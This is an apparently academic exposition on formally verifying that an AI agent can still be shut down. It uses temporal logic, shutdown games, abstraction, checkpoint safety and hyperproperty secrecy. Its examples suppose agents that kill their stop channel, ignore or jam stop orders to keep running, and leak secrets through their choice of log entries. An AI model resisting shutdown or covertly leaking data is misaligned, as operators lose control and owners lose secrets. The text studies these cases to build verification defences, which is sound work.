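A bisimilar model can still be large. If labels record only whether the agent is off, bisimulation lets us merge 0L with 1L and 1D with 0D, which reduces seven states to five. With n files, where n is at least 2, the smallest bisimilar model has n + 2 states, because the earlier states differ in their distance from the step that kills the channel. For thirty million files, that is 30,000,002 states. But bisimulation is stricter than this requirement needs. A model with three states, "live", "dead" and "off", gives the right answer for any such n, because every live state has a step to off. Some abstract models record a step as a must-transition when all the merged states share it.

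### Supervisory control, home states and termination

Control engineers studied the same form in the 1980s. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham modelled a machine as a source of event sequences, some of which count as completed tasks. A supervisor watches the events and can disable some of them, called controllable events. The supervised machine is nonblocking if every sequence it can produce can be extended to a completed task. If reaching the off state counts as completing a task, nonblocking is AG EF off.

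For the file-deleting agent, a supervisor only has to disable the step 2L → 1D. This is a ban on an event, which a halting monitor of the kind Schneider studied can enforce. The model is still needed to show that off stays reachable from every state once the ban is in place. If the supervisor cannot disable this step, perhaps because the channel sometimes fails on its own at 2L, it must keep the agent from ever reaching 2L by blocking the first deletion. The agent can then do no work and can only wait for shutdown.

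Petri nets describe concurrent systems as tokens moving between places. A home state of a Petri net is an arrangement of tokens that can be reached from every reachable arrangement. AG EF off requires off to be a home state, and full undo requires the initial state to be one.

Valmari calls a system "AG EF terminating" if every reachable state can lead to a terminal state, one with no outgoing steps. His main example, Peterson's algorithm, shows how a possibility requirement can be true for the wrong reason. The algorithm lets several processes share a critical section, a piece of code that only one process may execute at a time. Each process has to pass a series of gates. A waiting process can pass when no other process is at its gate or further on, or when another process arrives at the same gate.

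Valmari's first model contained an indexing error, so the value 0 meant both "not trying to enter" and "at the first gate". The checker still confirmed that a process could always reach its critical section. Every process kept requesting entry, so another process always arrived eventually and released the one that was waiting. Valmari then let each process stop for good. With two processes, the checker found an error in a graph of 163 states. One process stops before requesting entry, and the other waits at the first gate forever.

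The path to the critical section depended on another process's cooperation. A path to shutdown may have the same weakness if, for instance, an agent can switch off only after a second agent releases a lock. A modeller can expose this dependence by allowing every other party to stop.

Termination also simplifies checking. Valmari proves that in an AG EF terminating system, AG EF p holds exactly when every reachable terminal state satisfies p. If we ignore the idle loops of the file-deleting agent, its terminal states are off and 0D, and every state can reach one of them. Since 0D is not off, the agent violates AG EF off. A tool can check the termination condition in linear time by searching backwards from the terminal states.

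The same work shows that some carefully chosen partial models do preserve a possibility requirement. The stubborn set method explores only some of the available steps at each state. Its conditions require, among other things, that no sequence of omitted steps can disable a chosen one. At 2L, a tool that explores the step to off must therefore also explore the step that kills the channel. Together, the conditions require the tool to explore all three kinds of step at 2L. The reduced graph keeps every reachable terminal state, and Valmari proves that it is AG EF terminating exactly when the full graph is.

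### Safety and liveness for trees

Alpern and Schneider's division into safety and liveness applies to sets of runs, so it does not cover AG EF off. *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003) extends the division to requirements on trees of possible futures. It uses two kinds of partial tree. In a finite-depth tree, every branch stops at or before some fixed depth. In a non-total tree, at least one branch stops, but others may be infinite. Both kinds can be extended only by adding nodes below the points where they stop.

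A requirement is universally live if every finite-depth tree can be extended to satisfy it, and existentially live if every non-total tree can. It is universally safe if every violating tree has a finite-depth beginning that cannot be extended to satisfy the requirement, and existentially safe if every violating tree has a non-total beginning that cannot.

These definitions place AG EF off as follows:

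- It is universally live. Given any finite-depth tree, continue every unfinished branch with off forever. Every node then has a path to off.
- It is not existentially live. A non-total tree may already contain a complete infinite subtree without off, and extensions elsewhere cannot change that subtree.
- It is not safe in either sense. Take the tree with a single branch on which the agent stays on forever. Any beginning of it that stops is a finite sequence, and adding off at the end repairs it.

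So exploring an agent's possible futures to a fixed depth can never refute AG EF off, unless the exploration also detects when states recur. Adding a step limit gives AG EF≤m off, which is universally safe. If a node has no off within m steps, the tree down to m levels below that node is enough to show the violation. A deadline on runs had the same effect in the previous section.

Manolios and Trefler prove that every requirement on trees is the intersection of a universally safe requirement and a universally live one. The same holds if both parts are existential, or if the safe part is existential and the live part universal. It does not always hold if the safe part is universal and the live part existential. Their counterexample is AF p, and their theorem implies that AG EF off is another. The only universally safe requirement that AG EF off implies is the trivial one, which every tree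 satisfies.

### Checkpoints and restoration in agent runtimes

Some software that runs AI agents can save a checkpoint, fork an execution into branches, restore an earlier checkpoint and merge branches. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, study when these operations are safe. In their example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, gets approval for one purchase and authorises payment to supplier R. It then restores the checkpoint to look at supplier L. The restored workspace doesn't show the approval or the payment, so the agent may ask for a second approval or go ahead with a purchase from L as well.

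Such an agent therefore has no full undo. Restoring a checkpoint can bring back files but cannot withdraw an authorisation or a request already sent. Zheng and colleagues instead set a weaker requirement, that every execution the runtime allows must obey the policy and remain completable. For each result that is still required and still compatible with the execution so far, there must also still be a way to complete it. They prove that this matches a generalised form of nonblocking, which we can write for each result as AG (possible → EF complete).

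Checking only that some completion exists can miss the loss of a required plan, as another of their examples shows. A software release must support two plans. The normal plan obtains approval and then deploys, and the emergency plan deploys and then files a report. The policy permits both plans but forbids approval after deployment. If the agent deploys first, it can still complete the emergency plan, so the system is nonblocking in the ordinary sense, but the normal plan is no longer possible. If the runtime instead blocks deployment before approval, the emergency plan is impossible.

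The checking algorithm starts with all complete executions that obey the policy. It removes any execution that passes through a point where some result is still possible but has no completion left, and repeats until nothing changes. In the release example, the first round removes "deploy, report", because the normal plan has no completion after deployment. The second removes "approve, deploy", because the emergency plan now has no completion even at the start. Nothing remains, so the algorithm rejects the request and returns the order of removals as a proof. If some executions remain, they form the largest set the runtime can safely allow.

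This verdict avoids the problem of the three-state model because the checker does not use an over-approximation. The runtime accepts a finite model of the workflow only if the model's executions correspond one to one with the real ones, and it rejects tool calls outside the model. The agent's internal reasoning can remain unrestricted. The guarantee depends on a trusted runtime that mediates every relevant call and keeps records the agent cannot alter. It ensures only that the agent can finish, so the agent may still stop halfway.

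Zheng and colleagues also find that a trace or a list of authorisations is not enough information for an exact check. They divide the record into four parts: the workflow with its required results, which calls refer to the same action, past authorisations and progress, and the rules for calls that overlap an edit. For each part, they construct two situations that need different answers but look the same when that part is missing. In tests with 2 to 128 results, accepted requests took between 0.11 and 53.47 milliseconds to check. Larger workflows with many independent calls may take much longer to check, because the number of possible call orders can grow exponentially.

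### Corrigibility and what an algorithm can decide

An agent is corrigible if the people in charge of it can still correct it and shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) defines this for agents that act over several rounds. Its definition keeps shutdown possible by banning moves that would remove the option. If either party chooses shutdown, the agent must shut down. Until then, the agent may not disable, hide or press the off switch, or increase the expected loss of human control compared with doing nothing. Any agents it creates must obey the same rules.

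Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these rules. The proof relies on the halting problem: no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever halts. For any program, one can construct an agent that does nothing but run it, then takes a forbidden action if the program halts. Deciding whether this agent ever breaks the rules would decide whether the program halts.

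The theorem concerns whether a violation ever occurs on a run, which differs from AG EF off, but a small change adapts the proof. Suppose the agent keeps its stop channel live while it runs the program, and permanently disables the channel if the program halts. AG EF off is then true exactly when the program never halts, so no algorithm can decide it for arbitrary programs either. AG EF off is also harder to refute by running the agent than a ban on an action is. If an agent can take a forbidden action, a systematic search through longer and longer runs eventually finds it. To refute AG EF off, the search has to find a reachable state and show that no continuation from it reaches off, which may require checking infinitely many states in an infinite system.

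These results do not rule out verifying a particular agent. On a finite transition system, a checker can decide AG EF off by the backward search described above. Nayebi mentions restricting agents to a decidable class but thinks people are unlikely to do so. Zheng and colleagues suggest a less drastic option, which is to limit the tool calls to a finite model without restricting the agent itself.

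Nayebi prefers to limit the horizon, the number of steps the verifier examines. He claims that a randomised algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation within the horizon is exactly zero, and that the check can also protect private data. But the procedure in his proof estimates this probability from noisy samples and returns "safe" if the estimate is below one quarter, so an agent that breaks the rules in one run out of ten would usually pass. The procedure can separate agents that never violate the rules from agents that almost always do, which is enough when the agent and environment are deterministic. The proof does not establish his claim for agents that rarely violate the rules.

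A finite horizon also makes a version of AG EF off decidable if each state has finitely many next steps. To check that off is reachable within m steps from every state reached in the first H steps, a verifier can explore all possibilities to depth H + m. With b choices at each step, it may have to examine b^(H+m) paths, although recurring states reduce the work. Sampling runs does not replace this search, because off may be one step away from every state in a run that never reaches it.

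## Requirements that someone can force an outcome: alternating-time logic

The formula AG EF off can be true even if every path to off needs the agent's cooperation. An operator who orders a shutdown usually wants more. On a stricter view, an agent "can be shut down" only if the operator can shut it down no matter what the agent does.

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, call the two readings collaborative and adversarial possibility. Their example is a protocol for processors that share memory. An earlier specification used EF to say that every processor can always go on to read and write a memory cell. That formula is true even if a processor gets access only when the others let it. The adversarial version requires that every processor be able to get access no matter what the others do.

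The stricter requirement also carries over to larger systems. If a component can reach some state whatever its environment does, it can still do so after an engineer connects it to other components. A component that satisfies only EF p may lose its path to p, because that path may depend on actions the other components do not take.

### The shutdown game

Suppose a supervisor blocks the step that kills the stop channel, so that the file-deleting agent has only the states 3L, 2L, 1L, 0L and off. In each live state, the operator and the agent choose a move at the same time:

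| | Agent obeys | Agent ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Operator presses stop | off | carries on |
| Operator waits | carries on | carries on |

Carrying on means deleting a file or, at 0L, idling. AG EF off is true, because in every live state the operator might press the button and the agent might obey. But the operator cannot force a shutdown, because if the agent always ignores the button, the run is 3L, 2L, 1L, then 0L forever, however often the operator presses it.

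Alur and his co-authors model such situations as concurrent games. A concurrent game has states and labels like a transition system, plus a set of players, a list of moves for each player in each state, and a rule that gives the next state for every combination of moves. A transition system is the special case with one player.

A strategy for a player assigns a move to every finite history. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true at a state if the players in group A have strategies such that every run consistent with them satisfies φ, whatever the other players do. Equivalently, the members of A commit to their moves first in each round and the others then reply, so A's strategies have to work even against opponents who guess every move correctly.

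Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) puts one of these quantifiers directly in front of each temporal operator. It includes the earlier notation, since ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means "on every run" when the group A is empty and "on at least one run" when A contains all players.

The operator could also have a third move, "cut", which leads to off whether the agent obeys or ignores. For example, the operator might disconnect the power.

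| Formula | Read aloud | Button only | With cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG EF off | Off always remains reachable. | true | true |
| ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off | The operator can force a shutdown. | false | true |
| AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X off | The operator can always force one in the next step. | false | true |
| ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩G ¬off | The agent can keep itself running. | true | false |
| ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F off | The agent can force its own shutdown. | false | false |

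The cut-off adds no step to the transition system, since every live state already had a step to off. The two games therefore have the same runs and the same tree of possible futures, so any formula whose only path quantifiers are A and E has the same truth value in both. To show what the operator can force, a model has to record who controls each step.

A checker can evaluate ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off by searching backwards from off, as it does for EF off, but it adds a state only if the operator has a move there that leads into the set found so far whatever the agent chooses. The search adds nothing in the game with only a button, but adds all four live states in the first round in the game with the cut-off. Alur and colleagues show that checking ATL takes time proportional to the number of joint moves times the length of the formula. Strategies for ATL goals need no memory, so they can be written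 as one instruction per state. Checking ATL*, a richer logic that allows combinations such as "either finitely many requests or infinitely many grants" after ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, takes doubly exponential time.

### Relying on the agent to give in

Some operators may accept a button if the agent cannot refuse forever. Much depends on the exact assumption, as an example with a train shows. The train asks a gate controller for permission to enter, and the controller can grant, deny or delay the request. Without further assumptions, the train cannot force the controller to let it in.

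A weak fairness assumption rules out a controller that always has the option of granting a request but never does. This does not help the train, because the controller can deny every request, and after each denial it does not have the option of granting until the train asks again. Strong fairness requires the controller to grant infinitely often if it has the option infinitely often, so the train can get in by asking repeatedly.

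An operator with a button is in the same position as the train if the agent answers each press in a separate step. If we assume only that the agent never leaves a press unanswered forever, the agent can still refuse every press. Assuming that the agent sometimes obeys if the operator keeps pressing gives the operator a winning strategy, but this assumption already includes part of what the operator wanted to establish.

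### When neither side can decide

Even if one side cannot force an outcome, the other side may be unable to prevent it. Suppose the agent has two stop channels and can jam one of them in each step. The operator sends a stop order on one channel without seeing which one the agent is jamming, and the order works if that channel is clear. The operator cannot force the agent to be off in the next step, because the agent may jam the channel the operator uses, and the agent cannot force itself to stay on, because it may jam the other one. So ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X off and ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩X ¬off are both false.

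This cannot happen when the players take turns. In such a game, whenever the operator cannot force off, the agent has a strategy to avoid it. A modeller who replaces simultaneous moves with turns therefore gives one player a winning strategy that neither may have in the real system.

ATL strategies also exclude random choices. An operator who picks a channel at random in each step stops the agent within n steps with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, since each order has an even chance of getting through. Yet ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off is false, because for every fixed rule the operator might follow, there is a run in which the agent always jams the channel the operator uses. For this system, the requirement is stricter than most operators would need.

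### Alternating simulation

To certify an ability on a smaller model, an engineer needs a relation that keeps track of who makes each choice. Alur, Henzinger and colleagues (1998), in *Alternating Refinement Relations*, define one for any group of players and call it alternating simulation. Here the group is the operator alone, M is the concrete model and M′ the abstract one. As with ordinary simulation, a refuter plays against a prover. Each round starts from a state a of M′ and a state s of M with the same label, and has four moves:

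1. The refuter chooses a move for the operator in M′.
2. The prover chooses a move for the operator in M.
3. The refuter chooses a move for the agent in M, which determines the next state of M.
4. The prover chooses a move for the agent in M′, which determines the next state of M′. The two new states must have the same label.

M simulates M′ for the operator if the prover can keep going forever. In *Faster Algorithms for Alternating Refinement Relations*, Chatterjee, Chaubal and Kamath (2012) write the condition as one chain of quantifiers: for every operator move in M′ there is an operator move in M such that, for every agent move in M, there is an agent move in M′ that leads to another matching pair.

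The theorem concerns formulas in which every quantifier is ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ and negation applies only to basic facts. M simulates M′ for the operator exactly when every such formula true of M′ is also true of M. The same holds for any other group. Abilities therefore carry over from the simulated system to the simulating one, so the concrete model has to simulate the abstract one.

The proof turns a strategy for M′ into one for M. The operator plays the real game while keeping a copy of the abstract game. In each round, the abstract strategy gives a move, and the prover's second move translates it into a real one. The agent then responds, and the prover's fourth move translates this response back into the abstract game. The abstract run is consistent with the winning strategy, so it satisfies the goal, and the real run does too because it has the same labels. The argument extends to nested formulas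 by induction. *Observational Preorders for Alternating Transition Systems* (Demangeon, Dima and Varacca, 2023) compares systems directly by whether strategies transfer in this way, and proves that this comparison coincides with its version of alternating simulation.

Conversely, if the concrete model M does not simulate the abstract model M′, the refuter can win within a bounded number of rounds. The refuter's winning play can then be turned into a formula of nested ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X's that is true of M′ and false of M.

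The choice of group determines how the abstract model must approximate the concrete one. With nobody in the group, the first two moves disappear and the abstract model must match every step of the concrete one, so it is an over-approximation. With everyone in the group, the concrete model must match every step of the abstract one, so the abstract model is an under-approximation. To certify what the operator can force, the abstract model must under-approximate the operator, giving it no more power than it really has, and over-approximate the agent, giving it at least as much power as it really has.

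Henzinger, Majumdar and colleagues (2000), in *Abstract interpretation of game properties*, justify the same rule by noting that if a weaker component can win against a stronger environment, the original component can win against the original environment. They also show how to derive such models from program text. Combining a game requirement with an abstraction helped them find a subtle bug in a wireless communication protocol.

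### Who gets the extra choices

Existential abstraction adds steps without recording who controls them. For example, suppose the cut-off works through the channel that the original seven-state agent can kill at 2L. The operator can force off by cutting in a live state, but cutting has no effect in 1D and 0D.

The abstraction from the first section merges 3L, 2L, 1L and 1D into "work". If the operator cuts at work, the next state is off if the channel is live and done if the agent is in 1D. The abstract game can treat this uncertainty in two ways:

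| Who chooses the result of cutting at work? | ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X off at work | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| the operator | true | a false certificate for 1D |
| the agent | false | a true ability at 3L stays uncertified |

Both games have the same abstract steps, but in the first the operator gains a power that 1D does not provide. Adding behaviour "for everyone" is therefore unsafe for this kind of requirement, though it is harmless for universal requirements. In the second game, the operator must assume the worst case in every merged state, so anything they can force there they can also force in reality.

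A checker can use both games together. The operator can force the outcome in the real system if they can force it in the pessimistic game, and cannot if they fail even in the optimistic one. If the two games give different answers, as they do at the state "work", the abstraction is too coarse and the engineer has to split a state. Splitting "work" by channel leaves three states, "live", "dead" and "off". Cutting leads to "off" from every live state and from no dead state, so the two games now agree.

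An operator is most likely to want the requirement AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off, which means that they can force a shutdown from every reachable state. Simulation for the operator alone does not certify it, because AG is a quantifier for the empty group. For example, an abstract model might have two states, on and off, with cutting as the operator's only move at "on". This model satisfies the requirement, and the real agent simulates it for the operator, because the operator can cut at 3L too. But the real operator can also wait, and the agent may then reach 1D, where cutting does nothing.

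The certificate is sound if a single relation meets the conditions for both groups, so that the abstract model also covers every joint move. If the supervisor again blocks the step that kills the channel, a two-state model is enough. In state "on", waiting leads back to "on" and cutting leads to "off". This model certifies AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X off whether there are three files, thirty million, or an unspecified number.

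### What a proof for one group leaves open

Alternating simulation is about as easy to check as ordinary simulation. The problem is PTIME-complete, meaning it can be solved in polynomial time and is among the hardest problems that can. Chatterjee and co-authors reduced the running time from order (n·m)² to order m², where n is the number of states and m is the size of the transition relation.

A weaker relation, alternating trace containment, compares whole strategies. For every strategy the group has in the first system, it must have a strategy in the second that allows only traces that the first strategy also allows. The relation preserves formulas with a single ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ in front of a condition on runs. Alur, Henzinger and colleagues prove that deciding whether it holds is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case.

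A simulation for one group may establish nothing about other groups. The same paper proves three negative results:

- **The opposing players.** Suppose system 2 gives the operator every ability they have in system 1. The agent may still be able to force more in system 2 than in system 1. In the jamming game, let the agent of system 2 see which channel the operator uses before it jams one. The operator could force nothing before and has lost nothing, but the agent can now keep itself on.
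- **Smaller groups.** Two operators may together have the same abilities in both systems while one of them alone does not. In system 1, either operator can turn a key and stop the agent, but in system 2 both must turn their keys.
- **Larger groups.** Each operator may keep all their individual abilities while the pair loses one. In system 1, the agent stops exactly when both operators turn their keys. In system 2, two turned keys only allow the agent to stop if it chooses to. Either operator alone can prevent a shutdown in both systems, and neither alone can force one, but only in system 1 can they force one together.

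A safety case for an agent with several supervisors therefore needs a separate argument for each group whose powers matter and for each limit on what the agent can force.

These relations are also of limited use for testing. Janssen, Vaandrager and Tretmans (2019), in *Relating Alternating Relations for Conformance and Refinement*, point out that a tester who sees only inputs and outputs would struggle to design a realistic experiment that exposes a failure of alternating simulation. They consider even alternating trace containment too strong for such tests and propose a weaker relation. Under it, a new version must accept every input that the specification accepts, and may accept others. Refusing a stop order would then be an observable violation wherever the specification guarantees that the agent accepts it.

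### An operator who sees only part of the state

So far, a strategy could depend on the full state of the game. Now suppose the agent listens on either channel A or channel B and never switches, and the operator cannot see which one it uses. In each state, one of the operator's buttons turns the agent off in the next step, so ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X off is true in ordinary ATL. But the operator does not know which button to press. If a wrong press is harmless, they can press A and then B, which turns the agent off within two steps. If a wrong press locks both channels, no strategy is guaranteed to work.

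Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman let a player's strategy depend only on the facts the player can observe. They also require that the player can observe the facts in the goal, because they consider it meaningless to ask whether a player can reach a condition that the player cannot recognise. This second requirement excludes an operator who can cut the power to a remote machine but cannot see whether it shut down, even though such an operator may well be able to stop the agent running on it.

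Partial observation makes checking much harder. With one player in each ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩, the problem is EXPTIME-complete. For teams whose members see different facts, it is undecidable, so no algorithm can determine in every case whether a team of operators with separate dashboards can force a shutdown. A designer can avoid this by giving all the operators the same view and treating them as one player.

Splitting abstract states can also introduce an error here. If an engineer splits "on" into "listening on A" and "listening on B", the checker finds a strategy in which the operator presses the matching button, but the operator cannot follow it without knowing which button the agent is listening on. The finer model describes the agent accurately but overstates what the operator can force. Dimitrova and Finkbeiner adapt counterexample-guided refinement to games with incomplete information. Their abstraction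 tracks what the player can know, as sets of abstract states, and approximates the players' moves. The result is a finite game with full information that a checker can solve.

### Power, preferences and human operators

Much formal work on AI shutdown gives the agent a utility function and studies which moves it would choose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) studies a game in which a robot can block its own shutdown or cause it. The aim is a robot that does neither and still pursues its objectives when nobody shuts it down. In ATL terms, the human cannot force a shutdown, because the robot can block it. Safety then depends on the robot having preferences that keep it from doing so.

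The ATL and preference approaches disagree mainly about moves the agent could make but never would. An ATL requirement counts these moves, so a well-behaved agent fails if it could disable the shutdown button. Defenders of the preference approach can object that this rejects useful systems, since an agent with broad access to a computer may have many ways to interfere with a shutdown. But an ability claim needs no evidence about the agent's preferences, and it remains valid if training changed them in ways nobody noticed. It does require a complete list of the agent's moves, because if the modeller overlooks one, the model understates the agent's power and the theorem no longer applies.

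Recent ATL research includes tools that suit shutdown requirements. Timed ATL can express that a group can reach a state within k units of time whatever the others do, for example that an operator can stop an agent within five seconds. *On-The-Fly Symbolic Algorithm for Timed ATL with Abstractions* (2025) gives a way to check such requirements. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (2026) uses ATL* to express a game in which a runner crosses a network while a demon destroys its links, with versions for alternating and simultaneous moves. If an agent can delete the files its stop channel depends on, the agent corresponds to the demon and the operator to the runner.

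The ATL formula ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off means that a winning strategy exists, but a tired operator may not find it or follow it to the end. *Human-Artificial Interaction in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) notes that models of this kind generally assume that all agents act rationally with regard to their strategies. It suggests adapting the logics to human behaviour by allowing classes of agents that can follow several strategies at once. In the shutdown game, a designer can depend less on the operator's skill by requiring AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X off, since a single correct move is then enough from any state.

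## Requirements that compare runs: secrecy and fairness

Suppose the file-deleting agent reads each file before deleting it, one file contains a password, and anyone can read the agent's log. The owner wants the log to reveal nothing about the password. A single run cannot show whether the agent meets this requirement. If the agent writes a 1 in the log, this reveals nothing about the password if it would have written 1 for every password, but leaks information if it would have written 0 for some of them.

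Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, treat secrecy as a condition on the whole set of a system's traces. A requirement on single runs is a set of acceptable traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by the set of traces it can produce. All the information-flow policies they examined were hyperproperties, and none was a condition on single traces. Equal treatment is also a condition on the whole set of traces, since whether an agent treats two customers alike depends on what it does with both.

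A hyperproperty reduces to a condition on single traces exactly when an acceptable system stays acceptable after losing some but not all of its traces, and pooling the traces of acceptable systems gives another acceptable system. The first condition makes each trace of an acceptable system acceptable alone, and the second then makes any collection of such traces acceptable. Secrecy fails the second condition. An agent whose password and log are always 0 reveals nothing, and neither does an agent whose password and log are always 1. But if one agent can produce both traces, its log reveals the password.

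### Two definitions of secrecy in HyperLTL

*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) extends LTL so that a formula can refer to several traces at once. A formula in the extended logic, HyperLTL, starts with quantifiers over named traces, ∀π ("for every trace π") or ∃π ("for some trace π"). An ordinary LTL condition follows, with a trace name attached to every basic fact. For example, l_π means that l is true on π at the current moment. The quantifiers A and E cannot refer to several paths at once, because a second path quantifier discards the path that the first one chose.

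Let h be the secret, i a public input at the start and l the public output. Observational determinism is the requirement

∀π ∀π′. (i_π ↔ i_π′) → G (l_π ↔ l_π′)

Any two traces with the same public input must always have the same public output. If public inputs also arrive later, *Deciding Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Hahn, 2016) describes a version that requires the outputs to agree until the inputs differ.

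Some systems have harmless variation in their output, for instance because a scheduler decides which of two tasks runs first. Generalized noninterference allows this:

∀π ∀π′ ∃π″. G (h_π″ ↔ h_π) ∧ G (l_π″ ↔ l_π′)

For any two traces, there must be a third that combines the secret of the first with the public output of the second. An observer who sees an output then cannot rule out any possible secret, because each one can occur with that output.

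The smallest example has a secret bit h, one output bit l and no public input, so each trace is a pair (h, l). Observational determinism requires l to be the same in all pairs. Generalized noninterference requires every h that occurs to be paired with every l that occurs.

| Possible pairs (h, l) | Observational determinism | Generalized noninterference | What l reveals about h |
|---|---|---|---|
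| (0,0), (1,0) | true | true | nothing |
| all four | false | true | nothing for certain |
| (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) | false | false | l = 1 means that h is 0 |
| (0,0), (1,1) | false | false | everything |

Useful systems often have to reveal something, as a login screen reveals whether a password was correct. To allow this, Clarkson and colleagues write a version of observational determinism that compares only traces on which this answer is the same. They also express limits on the size of a leak. For a deterministic program whose secret is uniformly distributed, at most n bits leak if no 2ⁿ + 1 traces have the same public input and pairwise different outputs. For a limit of one bit, there must be no three such traces.

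### "For all" requirements survive the removal of runs

Observational determinism, the login rule and the limit on leaked bits all have the form ∀π₁ … ∀π_k. ψ, where ψ contains no quantifiers. If a set of traces T satisfies such a requirement, so does every subset of T. The truth of ψ depends only on the k chosen traces, and any k traces chosen from the subset are also in T, so they satisfy ψ.

An over-approximating model includes every trace of the agent, restricted to the facts that the requirement mentions. So if the model satisfies a "for all" requirement, the agent does too. The theorem for universal requirements in the first section is the case k = 1 for conditions on traces.

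Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement by removing traces is valid for exactly those hyperproperties that still hold after traces are removed. These include all safety hyperproperties, because every violation of one is visible in finitely many finite logs. If the smaller system can produce those logs, so can the larger one, which means the larger system was already in violation. Two logs with the same public input and different outputs violate observational determinism, so an auditor can find a violation by comparing sessions, and a monitor can do the same while the system runs. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2023) describes monitors that store earlier traces and compare new ones with them, and others that avoid storing traces by turning those seen so far into constraints on future ones.

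To prove a requirement about two traces, a checker can run two copies of the system side by side and look for a violation in the combined system. This method, self-composition, turns a safety hyperproperty with at most k traces in each violation into an ordinary safety property of k copies, which an engineer can prove with an invariant. The file-deleting agent has seven states, so two copies have 49 combined states. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* describes how to use self-composition with Lamport's logic, so that existing tools for checking industrial designs can also check these requirements.

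Some safety hyperproperties cannot be checked with any fixed number of copies of the system. Suppose a system splits each secret into k shares and must never reveal all the shares of any secret. For a fixed k, k traces can show a violation if each reveals a different share of the same secret. With no limit on k, a violation may take any number of traces to show.

### Why abstract models seem to leak

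"For all" secrecy requirements carry over from an over-approximation, but the over-approximation seldom satisfies them. Suppose an observer of the file-deleting agent sees whether it is working, done or off, and the secret is whether it has killed its channel. The requirement is that two runs look alike until the operator stops one of them:

∀π ∀π′. (work_π ↔ work_π′) W (off_π ∨ off_π′)

Here p W q means that p holds until q does, or forever if q never holds. The agent satisfies this requirement because every run that has not yet reached off shows three work states and then done, whichever step the agent takes at 2L.

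The three-state abstract model does not satisfy this requirement. After the first work state, one abstract run can go to done while another stays at work. The checker reports two runs with the same beginning and different outputs, which looks like a leak. The outputs differ because the abstraction merges states with different numbers of files left, not because of the channel.

Observational determinism requires that public inputs determine public outputs. Existential abstraction can break this property, because when two merged states lead to different outputs, the abstract state allows both. The two copies in a self-composition can then produce different outputs even if the corresponding real runs never would. An engineer can prevent this by keeping every fact that affects the output in the abstract state, but for thirty million files this again means thirty million work states.

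A better abstraction describes the pair of runs directly, with three states: "both at work with the same k", "both done" and "at least one off". Both copies start with the same k. Each step either lowers both values by one or switches at least one copy off, so the values stay equal while both copies are on, and if neither switches off, they finish together. This model certifies the requirement for any number of files. The engineer has to prove that the two values of k stay equal but doesn't need to know what they are.

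A certificate also covers only the observations that the model includes. Clarkson and colleagues give the example of a program that lowers a secret number to zero one step at a time. The program satisfies observational determinism if the observer sees only the final output, but someone who can measure its running time learns the number.

### The refinement paradox

Suppose a system can output 0, 1 or the secret bit h, and how it chooses is unspecified. All four pairs (h, l) of secret and output are possible, so the system satisfies generalized noninterference. Removing the traces (0,1) and (1,0) leaves the subset {(0,0), (1,1)}, in which the output reveals the secret completely. Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox.

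On one reading, which concerns development, the four pairs are a specification that lets the agent write any bit to its log, and the two remaining pairs are an implementation that always writes h. The specification allows every trace of the implementation, so the implementation is correct by the ordinary standard. *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* explains that this is called a "paradox" because a desirable property is lost under refinement. It also reports Roscoe's objection that only sophistry could call a process secure if it may behave insecurely.

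The same two sets also describe a failed verification. The real agent copies h to its log, but the modeller leaves out how the agent computes l, so the abstract model allows both values of l. A checker confirms generalized noninterference on this model even though the real agent leaks h. The model's extra behaviour reflects what the modeller does not know, but the check treats it as something the observer cannot know.

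An under-approximation can also make a false requirement appear true. If the modeller overlooks the case h = 1, the model has only the trace (0,0), which satisfies generalized noninterference trivially. Both kinds of model can therefore certify a false requirement, as they did for AG EF off. This is possible because generalized noninterference and AG EF off each have an "exists" inside a "for all". An over-approximation can add a trace that falsely satisfies the "exists", and an under-approximation can omit a trace that violates the "for all" because it has no matching trace.

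Whether the four-pair system is secure depends on how l is chosen. If a coin that is independent of h determines l, the output reveals nothing about h. But if each of the three options (0, 1 and h) has probability one third, an observer who guesses that h equals l is right with probability two thirds. *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* also considers a "mole" on the secret side, who leaks information through an agreed code. An AI agent that may choose freely between two harmless log entries could leak information in the same way.

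### Requiring determinism

Roscoe, Woodcock and Wulf, in *Non-interference through Determinism*, avoid the paradox by basing security on determinism, and show that refinement preserves their conditions. If a system's public view has no free choices left, a programmer cannot later make one depend on the secret. This remedy replaces an "exists" requirement with a "for all" requirement. In the small example, it rejects the system with all four pairs and accepts one that always writes 0.

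Clarkson and Schneider give reasons not to ban all visible variation. A scheduler that secrets cannot influence may order tasks in several ways, and modellers often use free choice when they do not know the probabilities. Language models usually sample their output at random, so a strict ban would reject most agents built on them.

A designer can treat the random seed as a public input, so that the requirement compares only runs with the same seed. If the output for each seed is the same for every secret, and the seed is independent of the secret, then the output's distribution is also the same for every secret. But this requirement excludes some secure systems. Suppose an agent encrypts a secret bit h by flipping it when a random bit that nobody else sees is 1, then publishes the result. The published bit is uniformly distributed whatever the value of h, so it reveals nothing about h. The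 agent still fails the requirement, because for any fixed random bit the published bit changes with h.

### Refinements that preserve secrecy

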